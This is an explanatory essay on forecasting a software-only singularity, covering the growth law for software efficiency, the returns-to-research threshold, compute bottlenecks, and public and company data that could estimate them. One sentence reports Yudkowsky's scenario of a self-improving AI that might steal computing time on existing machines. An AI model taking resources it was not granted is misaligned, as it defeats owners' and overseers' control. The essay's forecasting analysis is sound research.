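# Could AI companies' internal data settle forecasts of a software-only singularity?

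## What is a software-only singularity?

A software-only singularity is a hypothetical period in which progress in artificial intelligence keeps getting faster because AI systems improve AI software, while the stock of computing hardware stays the same. Some writers call it a software intelligence explosion. It builds on an older idea that machines able to design better machines would set off runaway improvement. Forecasting it has become a practical matter because AI companies now use their own systems for part of their research. Whether such a period is possible depends largely on how fast the returns to software research diminish.

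### How the loop works

"Software" here means everything in an AI system apart from the chips: the design of the neural network, the training methods, the training data, and the scaffolding, which is the code around a model that lets it use tools or work through a task in steps. Software efficiency is how much capability a given amount of computing yields, and its growth is called algorithmic progress. If a model of a certain ability needs half the computing it needed a year ago, software efficiency has doubled.

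As long as people do the research, better software does not produce more researchers, so a company has to hire them. If AI systems can do the research, the company can run many copies of its best model as researchers. Suppose they find a way to run each copy on half the computing power. The same chips can then run twice as many copies, or a smaller number of more capable ones, and this larger or more capable workforce looks for the next improvement. Even the first workforce could be very big, because training a model takes far more computing power than running a copy of it. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, estimates that the chips needed to train a leading model of that time could afterwards run probably hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second.

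Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, though, which works against the loop. Forethought illustrates both effects with imaginary AI researchers who each write one paper a month. It starts with one researcher, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. Suppose the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes eighteen. The workforce doubles each time while the work triples, so the doublings take 2 months, then 3, then 4.5, and progress slows. Now suppose each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1.1 months, and if the pattern continued, efficiency would become infinite at month eight.

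AI could also speed up its own progress through hardware, by helping to design better chips or by earning revenue that pays for more of them. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model these routes as separate economic loops and expect the larger ones to be slower. New chip factories take years to plan and build. Greenblatt and Mallen, two writers on AI risk, argue that they also attract attention. If a developer had to raise world chip production more than tenfold before its AI became dangerous, it would have to sell AI labour to firms such as ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines. Governments and suppliers would notice and would have some bargaining power. A loop that runs on chips already installed would not need their cooperation.

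The speed matters because people and institutions would not speed up along with the software. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) illustrates this by compressing the last hundred years into ten. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. The speed would also be a problem for the many proposals to regulate AI through computing hardware, for instance by requiring safety tests for any model trained with more than a set amount of computing. If software efficiency doubled every few weeks, such a threshold would soon be out of date.

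### From Good's argument to growth models

The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. The argument leaves out how much harder each further improvement might be than the one before.

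The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over that gap in a long online debate in late 2008, which they later published as a book. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) then recast the question as one about returns on investment, asking how much intelligence an AI gains when it uses its intelligence to improve itself. He illustrated the threshold for self-sustaining growth with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each fission in the reactor led to k further fissions on average. If k is below 1, the reaction dies away. The reactor reached a k of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes until the operators shut it down. In Yudkowsky's most explosive scenario, an AI reinvests its gains without waiting for new chip factories, though it might also buy or steal time on existing machines. He had no formula for the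 returns and asked others to supply one.

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones wrote down an equation for how research effort turns into productivity, and others have since applied it to farming, medicine and computer chips. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a paper from the research organisation Epoch AI, develops ways to fit the equation to software. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses it for its software sector, and Cunningham and colleagues start from it in their own models.

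### The growth law and the threshold

Write S for software efficiency and L for research labour, the thinking work that goes into AI research, whoever or whatever does it. The law is

(1/S) · dS/dt = θ · L^λ · S^(−β)

The left side is the proportional growth rate of software efficiency. On the right, θ only sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much faster progress gets when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is below 1, the rate less than doubles because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder new improvements become as software gets better.

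The returns to research, r, are the ratio λ/β. With computing fixed, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research labour when software efficiency grows at a constant rate. The growth rate stays constant only if L^λ rises exactly as fast as S^β. When labour doubles, L^λ grows by a factor of 2^λ, so S has to grow by a factor of 2^(λ/β), which is r doublings.

With a constant number of human researchers, the growth rate falls as S rises, for any β above zero. Automation removes the constant. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling S doubles the number of AI researchers, so L = cS for some constant c. Putting this into the law gives

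(1/S) · dS/dt = θ · c^λ · S^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up as software improves if λ is larger than β, which is equivalent to r exceeding 1. At r = 1, growth is exponential and each doubling takes as long as the last. Below 1, growth slows. Cunningham and colleagues state the condition for speeding up in a form that also covers more complicated loops, requiring that a 1% rise in S raise dS/dt by more than 1%. In the simple law, a 1% rise in S raises dS/dt by 1 + λ − β per cent, so the two conditions agree.

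The step L = cS is a stronger assumption than it may seem, because most measurements of software efficiency track the compute needed to train a model to a given level, whereas the loop depends on how much research the trained models can do. In a discussion under the essay by Greenblatt and Mallen, Greenblatt guessed that doubling training efficiency slightly more than doubles the research the models can do (a factor of 2^1.1), but said he had no very principled way of estimating this.

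For example, suppose λ = 1 and the first doubling of S after full automation takes 12 months. Each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. When λ = 1, β equals 1/r, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

| r | Each doubling, relative to the last | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Endless doublings by |
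|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 8.5 months | 3 months | 40 months | month 41 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 10.7 months | 7.6 months | 75 months | month 110 |
| 1 | 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 120 months | never |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 14.3 months | 24 months | 295 months | never |

The difference between r = 1.2 and r = 0.8 is small by the standards of economic measurement, but a thousandfold gain takes about six years at the first value and almost twenty-five at the second. The value of λ also affects the timing, though it doesn't change the threshold. If r stays at 2 but λ is halved, so that extra researchers get in each other's way more, the run that ended at month 41 ends at about month 75.

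No real process would follow these curves to the end, because there is some most efficient way to use a given set of chips, and r would fall towards zero as software approached it. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that software can improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten between the point when research is first fully automated and the effective limits. Six factors of ten are about twenty doublings, and in the r = 2 example the twentieth would take around twelve hours. Pretraining a leading model today can occupy large data centres for months, so the equation would stop describing real progress well before then, though Forethought replies that better software could also shorten training runs. Progress might also stall partway. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one component of the software until the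 other components limit further gains. For instance, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

Progress can be fast at first even if r is below 1. With r = 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, Forethought calculates a gain of about 30-fold in a little under a year before progress slows substantially. Whether r is above or below 1 might matter little to a government that had to respond during that year.

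### Automation share, uplift and acceleration

Public discussion of the loop often conflates three quantities that can differ widely. The automation share is the fraction of research work that AI does or leads. Uplift is how much more a person or team gets done with AI than without it. Acceleration is the current rate of capability progress divided by an earlier rate.

An automation share of 80%, an uplift of 5 and a 1.6-fold speedup in overall progress can all describe the same company in the same month. In an invented example, AI does 80% of the work that a company's researchers used to do, without taking any of their time, and the other 20% takes them as long as ever. They can therefore finish five times as many projects. If λ is 0.5, five times the research labour makes software progress about 2.2 times as fast (the square root of five). If better software had supplied half of the company's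 progress and larger training runs the other half, and the contribution from training runs continues at the same pace, overall progress is about 1.6 times as fast as before.

The automated share, the uplift and the acceleration can diverge even further. If researchers spend as long checking the AI's work as they would have spent doing it, the share stays at 80% but the uplift disappears. A company with no automation can accelerate by buying chips faster. A measured acceleration of 1.6, even if it is real and caused by AI, could be a single step up to a new pace. A software-only singularity requires each gain to produce a larger one, which depends on r.

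Fully automating AI research would not guarantee a software-only singularity. Cunningham and colleagues define "R&D automatability" as the point where AI can make technological improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost. "Self-sustaining acceleration" also requires that diminishing returns be weak enough. They therefore disagree with I. J. Good, who wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. To relate reported uplift to the condition for acceleration, they estimate how much research productivity rises with each one-point gain on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks. They calculate that acceleration requires a 15% rise per point and estimate that the actual rise has been roughly 9% since coding agents arrived, with signs that it is increasing.

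### The dispute

Forecasters disagree about whether r is above the threshold. Forethought's best guess, after allowing for the possibility that scarce computing for experiments holds research back, runs from about 0.5 to 2, while Greenblatt puts the chance that a software-only singularity is feasible at roughly 50%. The estimates are uncertain partly because outsiders have to rely on indirect measures. Erdil and colleagues, for example, estimated research effort in several fields by counting how many people published papers, which is a poor measure of effort inside a company that publishes little. The AI companies know how many researchers they employ, how much computing goes to experiments and how quickly their software is becoming more efficient. They also know how much computing they spend on running AI systems as researchers, for which Cunningham and colleagues found no public data.

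## Which measurements would decide whether one is possible?

AI companies might be able to settle the question by sharing their internal records. The strongest version of this claim is that their ordinary records already determine every number in the growth law. If so, forecasters disagree about r only because they cannot see the records, and an auditor who could see them would be able to tell who is right.

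Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, come closest to saying that internal company data could settle the forecasts. They argue that much of the relevant data will exist only inside the companies, which use new AI systems internally first and could automate a large part of their research without anyone outside noticing. Two co-authors, Jakub Pachocki and Jack Clark, work at OpenAI and Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues name the biggest gaps in the data: how fast efficiency grows inside companies, how companies divide research spending between people, data, experiments and AI systems that do research, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Neither group claims that these figures would end the dispute. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, want new experiments,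 some of which only an organisation with enough compute for a leading training run could do. They doubt that even these would "solve" the question.

An AI company routinely keeps payroll and compute logs, but it knows how well its researchers would have done with a tenth of the compute only if it has run that experiment. Most of the unknowns depend at least partly on data from such experiments.

| Unknown | Record that would measure it | Would a company have it? | What outsiders can see |
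|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research | Yearly efficiency gains, set against growth in researchers, experiment compute and compute for AI researchers | Mostly, but without the outside research it draws on | Estimated efficiency gains, total headcounts, published papers |
| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Progress of teams with randomly varied labour and compute | Only if it ran the trial | How hiring and compute use respond to wages and chip prices |
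| Carry-over from small models to large ones | The gain from the same idea at several model sizes, failures included | Probably for ideas it adopted, less often for ideas it dropped early | Published techniques, tests on small models |
| How well parallel AI researchers add up | Progress on one problem with 10, 100 and 1,000 copies | Usage logs, but no comparison without a trial | Runs of public models on public problems |
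| AI's contribution to research now | Spending on AI researchers; output of staff with randomly assigned older and newer models | The spending, yes; the comparison only if it ran the trial | Company statements, staff surveys, benchmarks |

### Returns to research

The growth law in its simplest form has labour as its only input. To add experiment compute, C, replace L with a research input F that depends on both:

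(1/S) · dS/dt = θ · F(L, C)^λ · S^(−β)

The ratio λ/β now gives the total returns, which are the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research input. Cunningham and colleagues show that when efficiency grows at a steady rate, total returns equal the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input.

Cunningham and colleagues measure research input as an average of the growth in each ingredient, weighted by spending. Suppose a company spends 30% of its research budget on people, 60% on experiment compute and 10% on running AI researchers, and these grow 2x, 3x and 10x in a year. Research input then grows by 2^0.3 × 3^0.6 × 10^0.1, or about 3x. If efficiency also tripled, total returns are 1. If the compute for AI researchers had grown 100x instead of 10x, research input would have grown 3.8x and total returns would be 0.83. These figures are invented,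 but OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had risen 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues do not know how much money that represents, so they leave it out of their calculation.

Spending works as a weight only if the company divides its budget efficiently. Otherwise the weights reflect what its managers believe about the value of each input. A company's accounts also omit research done elsewhere. Ho and Whitfill point out that OpenAI's work often draws on academic papers, and that a key component of the transformer, the design behind most language models, came from computer vision. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research inside companies, so counting it would lower the measured growth of research input and raise the estimated returns.

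Outsiders have less reliable figures for both parts of the ratio. Published estimates of the yearly efficiency gain range from 3x to 10x, and the training compute of models since 2024 is uncertain. Headcounts usually cover all employees, including sales and operations staff.

### One history, two answers

Calculating *r* requires knowing labour's weight in research as well as total returns, because *r* measures the returns to labour with compute held fixed. Suppose research input is *L*^*a* · *C*^(1−*a*), where *L* is labour, *C* is compute and *a* is labour's weight. A 1% rise in labour alone then raises research input by *a*%, so *r* equals *a* times the total returns.

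The following numbers are illustrative, not an estimate. They come from Greenblatt's rough figures for recent years: efficiency up 3x a year (the low end of his range), labour up 1.6x and compute up 4x. The labour figure is already discounted for researchers getting in each other's way.

If a is 0.9, research input grew about 1.75x a year. Total returns are then ln 3 / ln 1.75, or about 1.96, and r is about 1.76, so the loop accelerates. If a is 0.3, research input grew about 3x a year. Total returns are then about 0.99 and r is about 0.30, so the loop fades.

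When labour and compute each grow at a steady rate, a large weight on labour with weak diminishing returns and a small weight with strong ones can both fit the record exactly. Only data in which the growth rate of one changes relative to the other can distinguish them. If compute had stopped growing while labour kept rising 1.6x a year, yearly efficiency gains would eventually have settled at about 2.3x with the large weight and 1.15x with the small one.

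On these figures, the dividing line is a labour weight of about 0.69. Greenblatt guessed, partly from poll questions, that researchers would work 2.5 times more slowly with a tenth of the compute, which implies a labour weight of 0.6. That gives an r of about 0.8, or almost exactly 1 if efficiency grew 4x a year. A company could also estimate the weight from its budget, again assuming that it spends efficiently. Ho and Whitfill guess that compute takes about two thirds of research spending, which would give labour a weight of one third.

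### When compute is hard to replace

The formula L^a · C^(1−a) has a convenient property that may be false. Another tenfold rise in labour always raises research input by the same proportion, however scarce compute has become. Economists relax this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). The elasticity, σ, describes how a company changes its mix of inputs when prices change. If compute becomes 1% dearer relative to labour, a company that minimises its costs raises its ratio of labour to compute by σ per cent. "Constant" means that σ is the same at every mix. In symbols,

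F(L, C) = [a · L^ρ + (1−a) · C^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

As σ approaches 1, this becomes L^a · C^(1−a). When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so as labour grows, L^ρ approaches zero and research input approaches a ceiling of (1−a)^(1/ρ) · C.

Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, calculates such ceilings for a company where labour and compute start with equal weight. With his set-up and λ equal to 1, the pace of software progress relative to today, on the same chips, would be:

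| σ | ρ | Twice the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.41x | 32x | no ceiling |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 1.41x | 18x | 1,024x |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 1.40x | 10x | 32x |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 1.38x | 4.9x | 5.7x |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.33x | 2x | 2x |

The ceiling stops a software-only loop because improvements keep getting harder to find. Once research input can barely rise, the S^(−β) term in the growth law keeps falling as software improves, so growth slows no matter how large λ/β is. Only a negative β would prevent this, and then even a fixed staff of people would make faster and faster progress.

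Estimates of σ from other parts of the economy range from roughly 0.45 to 0.87, with 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Davidson thinks AI research is more flexible because abundant AI researchers could design better experiments, run smaller ones and stop the failures early, while factories have no real equivalent. The economic studies also compare workplaces whose labour-to-capital ratios differ by about a factor of two, while the loop would multiply labour by thousands. In the table, doubling labour produces almost the same result at every σ, so such studies provide little evidence about the columns further right.

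In the comments under Davidson's essay, Greenblatt objected to low values of σ. Compute for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, and the number of researchers by perhaps three or four. If the two were poor substitutes, labour should by now be so scarce that extra compute is nearly useless, yet companies keep buying it. Davidson found this convincing against a model in which the input is raw compute. The argument is weaker if progress depends on experiments close in size to the leading models. Those models have grown so much that a company can probably run no more such experiments than it could ten years ago, so labour has not become much scarcer relative to experiments. So it is also unclear how compute should be measured. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two versions of the CES model to figures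 for four companies and got conflicting answers.

Some versions of the model remove or raise the ceiling. Better software can reduce the compute each experiment needs, and if a test model needs half as much, the same chips can run twice as many tests. Labour and experiments then both double whenever efficiency doubles, so research input doubles at any σ, and the loop accelerates if λ/β is above 1. This fails if experiments have to stay near the size of the leading models, because a test that takes 1% of a company's compute still takes 1% after the software improves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) instead applies a σ below 1 to research tasks. In its model, some tasks need a person, but their share shrinks as AI improves, so the ceiling that human labour imposes can rise. The paper leaves a full account of compute to later work.

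The direct way to measure σ is to run a trial. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give teams random amounts of labour and compute, or save money by varying AI labour instead of human labour. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Under the CES formula, those three answers are just enough to work out a, σ and λ, but they would have to be implausibly precise. A manager should expect doubling the researchers to speed up progress by 41% if σ is 1 and by 38% if it is 0.71. With a hundred times the labour, progress would be ten times as fast if σ is 1 and about four times as fast if it is 0.71. A trial could detect that difference, but AI labour is the only kind that a company could plausibly vary that much.

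### From small models to large ones

The scarcity of compute depends partly on how large experiments have to be. If a company can test an idea on a small model and trust the result, a fixed stock of chips supports a very large number of tests.

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) sorted past advances by whether their benefits already appear in small models. He and colleagues at the University of Chicago trained a cut-down version of GPT-2, with about 165 million parameters, and measured how much compute different techniques saved. Three techniques that help models of all sizes together reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. Multi-query attention, which reduces memory use and is now common in large models, did not reduce training compute at this size. From the literature, Josephson estimated that the transformer reduces the compute needed by a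 factor of 10 to 50 at large scale, and that advances that need a lot of compute account for perhaps 99% of the total gain.

If that is right, a fixed stock of chips would slow the search for the improvements that matter most. But the evidence is thin. Josephson's group tested models at only one small size and relied on the literature for the rest. They measured only how well models predict text, and left out the later training stages, where much recent progress has occurred. Almost all of the large advances they found were the transformer and its descendants, so the 99% figure depends heavily on a single invention.

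Davidson argues that if progress required experiments near the size of the leading models, it should have slowed over the past decade, because the world can run fewer such experiments than before. Josephson replies that "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of top-end chips, which may be enough to reveal an advance that wouldn't show up in a really small model. Nobody outside the companies can check this, because it depends on internal data about the size of their experiments.

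In an extreme case from Cunningham and colleagues, capability equals min(S, T) · T, where S is the level of software and T is training compute. Better software then raises capability only while S is smaller than T. Once S reaches T, new algorithms add nothing until the company trains with more compute, so the loop stops however productive its researchers are.

To measure carry-over, a company would need the gain from each idea at several model sizes. A company that tests promising ideas on progressively larger models would have this data for the ideas it adopted. But the data could mislead, because the dispute is about ideas that looked useless on small models, and the company may never have tested those on large ones.

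### Many researchers at once

A company with enough chips could run a very large number of AI researchers, but nobody knows how much that many would speed up progress. The exponent λ describes this. If λ is 0.7, a thousand times the labour makes progress about 126 times as fast when nothing else limits it. If λ is 0.4, progress is only about 16 times as fast. Greenblatt took his value of 0.7 from an earlier takeoff model.

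A growth law with a single exponent may also be the wrong model. Ho and Whitfill note that with unlimited researchers, the law predicts unlimited progress in five minutes, even though experiments take time and some ideas build on earlier ones. The longest wait is probably for training runs, which Chan and colleagues say can take three months or more. Ho and Whitfill describe an alternative by the economist Phil Trammell, in which research effort and existing software are complements, so suddenly adding many researchers has a limited effect. This model avoids the absurd prediction but is harder to estimate.

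AI researchers might also become faster or more capable, and these changes could matter more than how many there are. In a survey Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Eight people's guesses are weak evidence, but even an accurate headcount wouldn't measure such an effect.

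A company can learn from its usage logs how many copies of a model it ran and what they produced, but not what a tenth as many would have produced. To find out, it would have to give the same problem to groups of different sizes. Outsiders can do this too with public models, if they can pay for the computing, although a public problem may divide into parallel parts more easily than real research does.

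### What AI contributes now

Companies can report how much of their code AI writes or how much faster their staff feel, but the growth models depend on how much research effort rises when AI gets slightly better. The 15% threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated is based on this quantity. The best test would randomly assign researchers either the new AI model or the previous one and compare what they achieve.

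They also describe a way to calculate the rise from a company's accounts. If one more point on the capability index makes AI labour γ per cent more effective, research effort rises by γ per cent times the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. They estimate γ at roughly 15 to 30. On those figures, a company would reach the 15% threshold only if it spent at least half of its research budget on running AI researchers. The estimate of γ is rough because it combines two studies of different tasks and older models, but a company could quickly look up its spending share.

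### Evidence that would change a forecaster's mind

A January 2026 post, *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, lists observations that would make its author more confident in such a takeoff. The most immediate would be efficiency at the major companies doubling in less and less time. The author gives this limited weight because growing experiment compute could produce the same pattern, a problem that also affects Greenblatt's figures.

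The author would count any good randomised trial of labour's effect, or any study that separates labour from compute, as strong evidence. Other items on the list can be checked without access to a company. If progress kept accelerating after chip production neared its limits, labour would be the more likely cause. If academics with a few chips, or Chinese companies under export restrictions, kept making large contributions, that would suggest experiments need less compute than sceptics think. If breakthroughs as big as the transformer kept arriving at steady intervals, that would suggest ideas are not running out quickly. The author ranks large uplift from AI coding low, because they expect the main constraint to be judgement about which research to pursue once AI can do the rest.

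These public signs also have limits, because leading companies may already have made the discoveries that academics publish, and researchers often recognise a breakthrough only years later. The author expects some evidence within a year and "reasonably decisive evidence by 2030", but worries that companies in a race may not disclose their progress.

A commenter under the post doubted that measurements of today's research could settle the question. The commenter thought a software-only singularity would depend on some mental ability, such as learning from far fewer experiments, that AI systems can increase but people hardly can. Data on human researchers would then be no guide to what happens once that ability starts to grow. The author replied that early AI systems that do research will probably resemble a large human workforce, especially while people still manage them, so weak returns now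 would make the first stage of the loop less likely.

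## What have estimates from public data shown?

Researchers outside the companies have estimated the returns to research, the elasticity of substitution and, in 2026, the strength of the whole loop. Many of their results are so close to the threshold that changing one uncertain input moves them across it.

### Returns to research in chess and other software

The most detailed record comes from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers publish how much each update raises the program's Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. Erdil and colleagues used a rule relating rating to computing time to convert these gains into software efficiency, counting about 99 Elo points as a doubling of efficiency. They measured research input by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes.

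Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, the researchers' own summary, gives an r of 0.83 for chess, with a standard error of 0.15. This is only slightly more than one standard error below the threshold of 1, so the true value could be on either side. The estimate may also cover labour and experiments together, because each test uses computing time as well as a developer's idea. If so, the returns to labour alone, with compute fixed, would be lower.

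For four other fields, the researchers had a single figure each: the average rate at which efficiency had grown. They compared it with growth in the number of people publishing on the subject. Starting from a wide range of possible values for r, they calculated which values fitted that one figure best. Forethought lists the central estimates:

- 1.1 for linear programming, a method of finding the best solution under linear constraints
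- 1.4 for computer vision, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4
- 1.6 for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error
- 3.5 for programs that check whether a logical formula can be true

All four estimates are above 1, but Epoch AI says the finding is not statistically significant, and it gives more weight to the chess estimate. The estimates also cover different kinds of efficiency. The vision estimate is about how much compute training needs, and the reinforcement learning estimate is about how much experience a system needs. Neither is quite the kind of efficiency that the software feedback loop depends on.

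The count of researchers is the weakest part of these estimates. Erdil and colleagues show why using a much longer record, American productivity from 1948 to 2014. Productivity and the number of researchers rose together so steadily that the 67 yearly figures provide only about as much information as three independent ones for estimating λ and β separately. The ratio r is easier to estimate, but only if we assume that research affects productivity at all, and the data could not rule out, by the usual statistical standards, that the number of researchers had no effect.

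The estimate also depends on who counts as a researcher. For chess, the relevant group could be the people who work on the leading programs or everyone who studies game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow group usually grows faster. If efficiency and the narrow group both triple every year while the broad group grows by half, counting the narrow group gives returns of 1 and counting the broad group gives returns of 2.7.

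Forethought added a rough estimate for algorithms in general. On problems with large datasets, the median class of algorithm became 28% more efficient each year, while American programming jobs and computing degrees grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 4. Forethought then reasoned that most of the estimates omit two sources of progress. Techniques applied after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and scaffolding, might raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities, as opposed to old ones achieved with less compute, might double it again. Forethought's best guess was therefore that r is between 1 and 4.

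It halved that range, to between 0.5 and 2, because compute for experiments would not grow in a software-only loop. Researchers would also lose a source of easy discoveries, since each increase in scale had let them look for algorithms that nobody could try before. These arguments are reasonable, but the factors of two are judgements, and a single factor of two is enough to move the chess estimate from below the threshold to well above it.

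*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses figures for AI companies instead and gets a lower estimate. Its growth rates correspond to efficiency rising about 3x a year, research compute 3.7x and staff 2.3x. With a weight of two thirds on compute, total returns are slightly below 1. Returns to labour alone, which matter when compute is fixed, are about 0.3. Most of the difference from Forethought's range comes from the weight on compute.

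### Staffing and compute at four companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well labour can replace compute. They assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of staff and research compute for the amount of research it wanted to do. Under the CES formula, this implies

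ln(C/L) = constant + σ · ln(w/p)

where w is the wage, p is the price of a unit of compute and σ is the slope to be estimated.

This version gave a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Labour could then easily substitute for compute, so scarce compute would not stop the loop. In the long run, the loop would accelerate whenever λ/β was above 1, whatever labour's weight in research.

The other version assumes that research depends on experiments close in size to the leading models, so it replaces C with C/T, where T is the compute a company uses to train its models. This gave a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

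The two versions disagree because they use prices that moved in opposite directions relative to wages. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies shifted their spending towards it, as they would if compute could easily replace labour. But the leading models grew so fast that the price of one experiment at their size rose faster than wages. Companies that spend a growing share of their budget on something that is getting more expensive probably cannot easily replace it.

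Whitfill and Wu had to infer most of the data:

- **Staff:** They took total headcounts from PitchBook, a business database, and assumed that researchers were a constant share of employees.
- **Wages:** They used the accounts of DeepMind and OpenAI where these existed. For other years and companies they relied on job advertisements, salary websites and news reports.
- **Compute prices:** They used rental rates for the chips that each company was probably using.
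- **Training compute:** They added up Epoch AI's estimates for the models that each company released in a year. If it released no major model, they repeated the previous year's figure.
- **Research compute:** They set it at one third of training compute for every company in every year, because of one news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

The last assumption weakens the second version most. If research compute is always a third of training compute, every company can run the same number of leading-size experiments every year. The data then contain no variation in the number of these experiments, which is the input whose scarcity is in question. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio changed over time.

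The assumed ratio of experiment compute to training compute may be far off even for 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent 90% of its research and development compute that year on experiments and 10% on final training runs. By that estimate, the ratio was nine to one, not one to three. If the assumed ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, the constant in the regression would absorb the error. A company's yearly split between experiments and final training runs would show whether the factor stayed the same.

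The disagreement remained when the sample included only DeepMind or only the years since 2020. A different way of calculating compute prices lowered the first estimate from above 1 to 0.89. The study has so few observations and so much imputed data that it gives little reason to prefer either answer.

### How fast does software efficiency grow?

Researchers also disagree about how fast software efficiency grows each year, and nearly every estimate of r depends on that rate. Anson Ho reviewed the evidence in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 Epoch AI newsletter. The estimates for pretraining, the long first stage of training, range from about 1.1x to 300x a year, including their margins of error.

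Estimates commonly use one of two methods. The first takes a fixed level of capability and tracks how much training compute successive models needed to reach it. Few models are suitable for any one level, so the trend may depend on a handful of points, and some trends imply absurd rates such as 30,000x a year. The second fits a statistical model to the compute, capability and release date of many models. Ho assumed in one of his papers that all companies have equally good software at any given date. Parker Whitfill pointed out that this is false and that correcting it could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times lower.

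The estimates differ partly because they cover different parts of training. Cunningham and colleagues list 3x a year for pretraining alone, and 3.5x and 10x for the whole of training. The 10x is Ho's best guess, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x. It allows for the stages after pretraining, but companies publish too little about the compute used in those stages for anyone to measure a trend. On the other hand, companies may tune models to the benchmarks, which would exaggerate progress.

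Better training data may account for much of the growth. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency grew 10x a year, the later model should be about a million times as efficient. Their designs do not seem different enough to explain that. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate the larger BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. But somebody has to train the larger model first, so it is unclear how far a company with a fixed stock of chips could repeat such gains.

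Total returns to research depend heavily on how fast efficiency grows. If research input triples each year, total returns are 0.63 if efficiency doubles each year and 3.6 if it grows 50-fold.

### Innovations that pay off at large scale

Part of the measured growth may not come from new research. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, an older type of network for processing text. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient when trained with 10^15 arithmetic operations, and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10^16. Ho reports that extending the trend to 10^23 operations makes the transformer more than 20,000 times as efficient, or about 2.2x a year.

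Most of this gain came from the transformer and from a better division of the training budget between model size and amount of data. The other innovations in the study added little, and their benefits did not grow with scale.

If this is right, a company could adopt the transformer once, do no further research and appear to make software progress every year by training larger models. The usual estimates would count that progress as the result of research. This part of the growth would stop once the company stopped adding compute, so estimates of r from past data would be too high for a software-only loop.

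According to Cunningham and colleagues, the same study found pretraining progress of about 1.5x a year at small scale and 2.5x at the scale of the leading models. With research input tripling each year, these rates give total returns of 0.37 and 0.83.

The figures for large models depend on trends continuing over at least five more factors of ten in compute, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and below 10^17 for the LSTM. The study also leaves out better data and later training stages. Ho adds that AI capabilities improved during the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

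The past pattern may also not continue in a software-only loop. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large models because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute were fixed, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well at the existing scale, as some academic groups already do. Historical progress at a fixed scale might then understate what AI researchers could achieve. However, there may be fewer methods that work well at a fixed scale.

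### Is the loop strong enough now?

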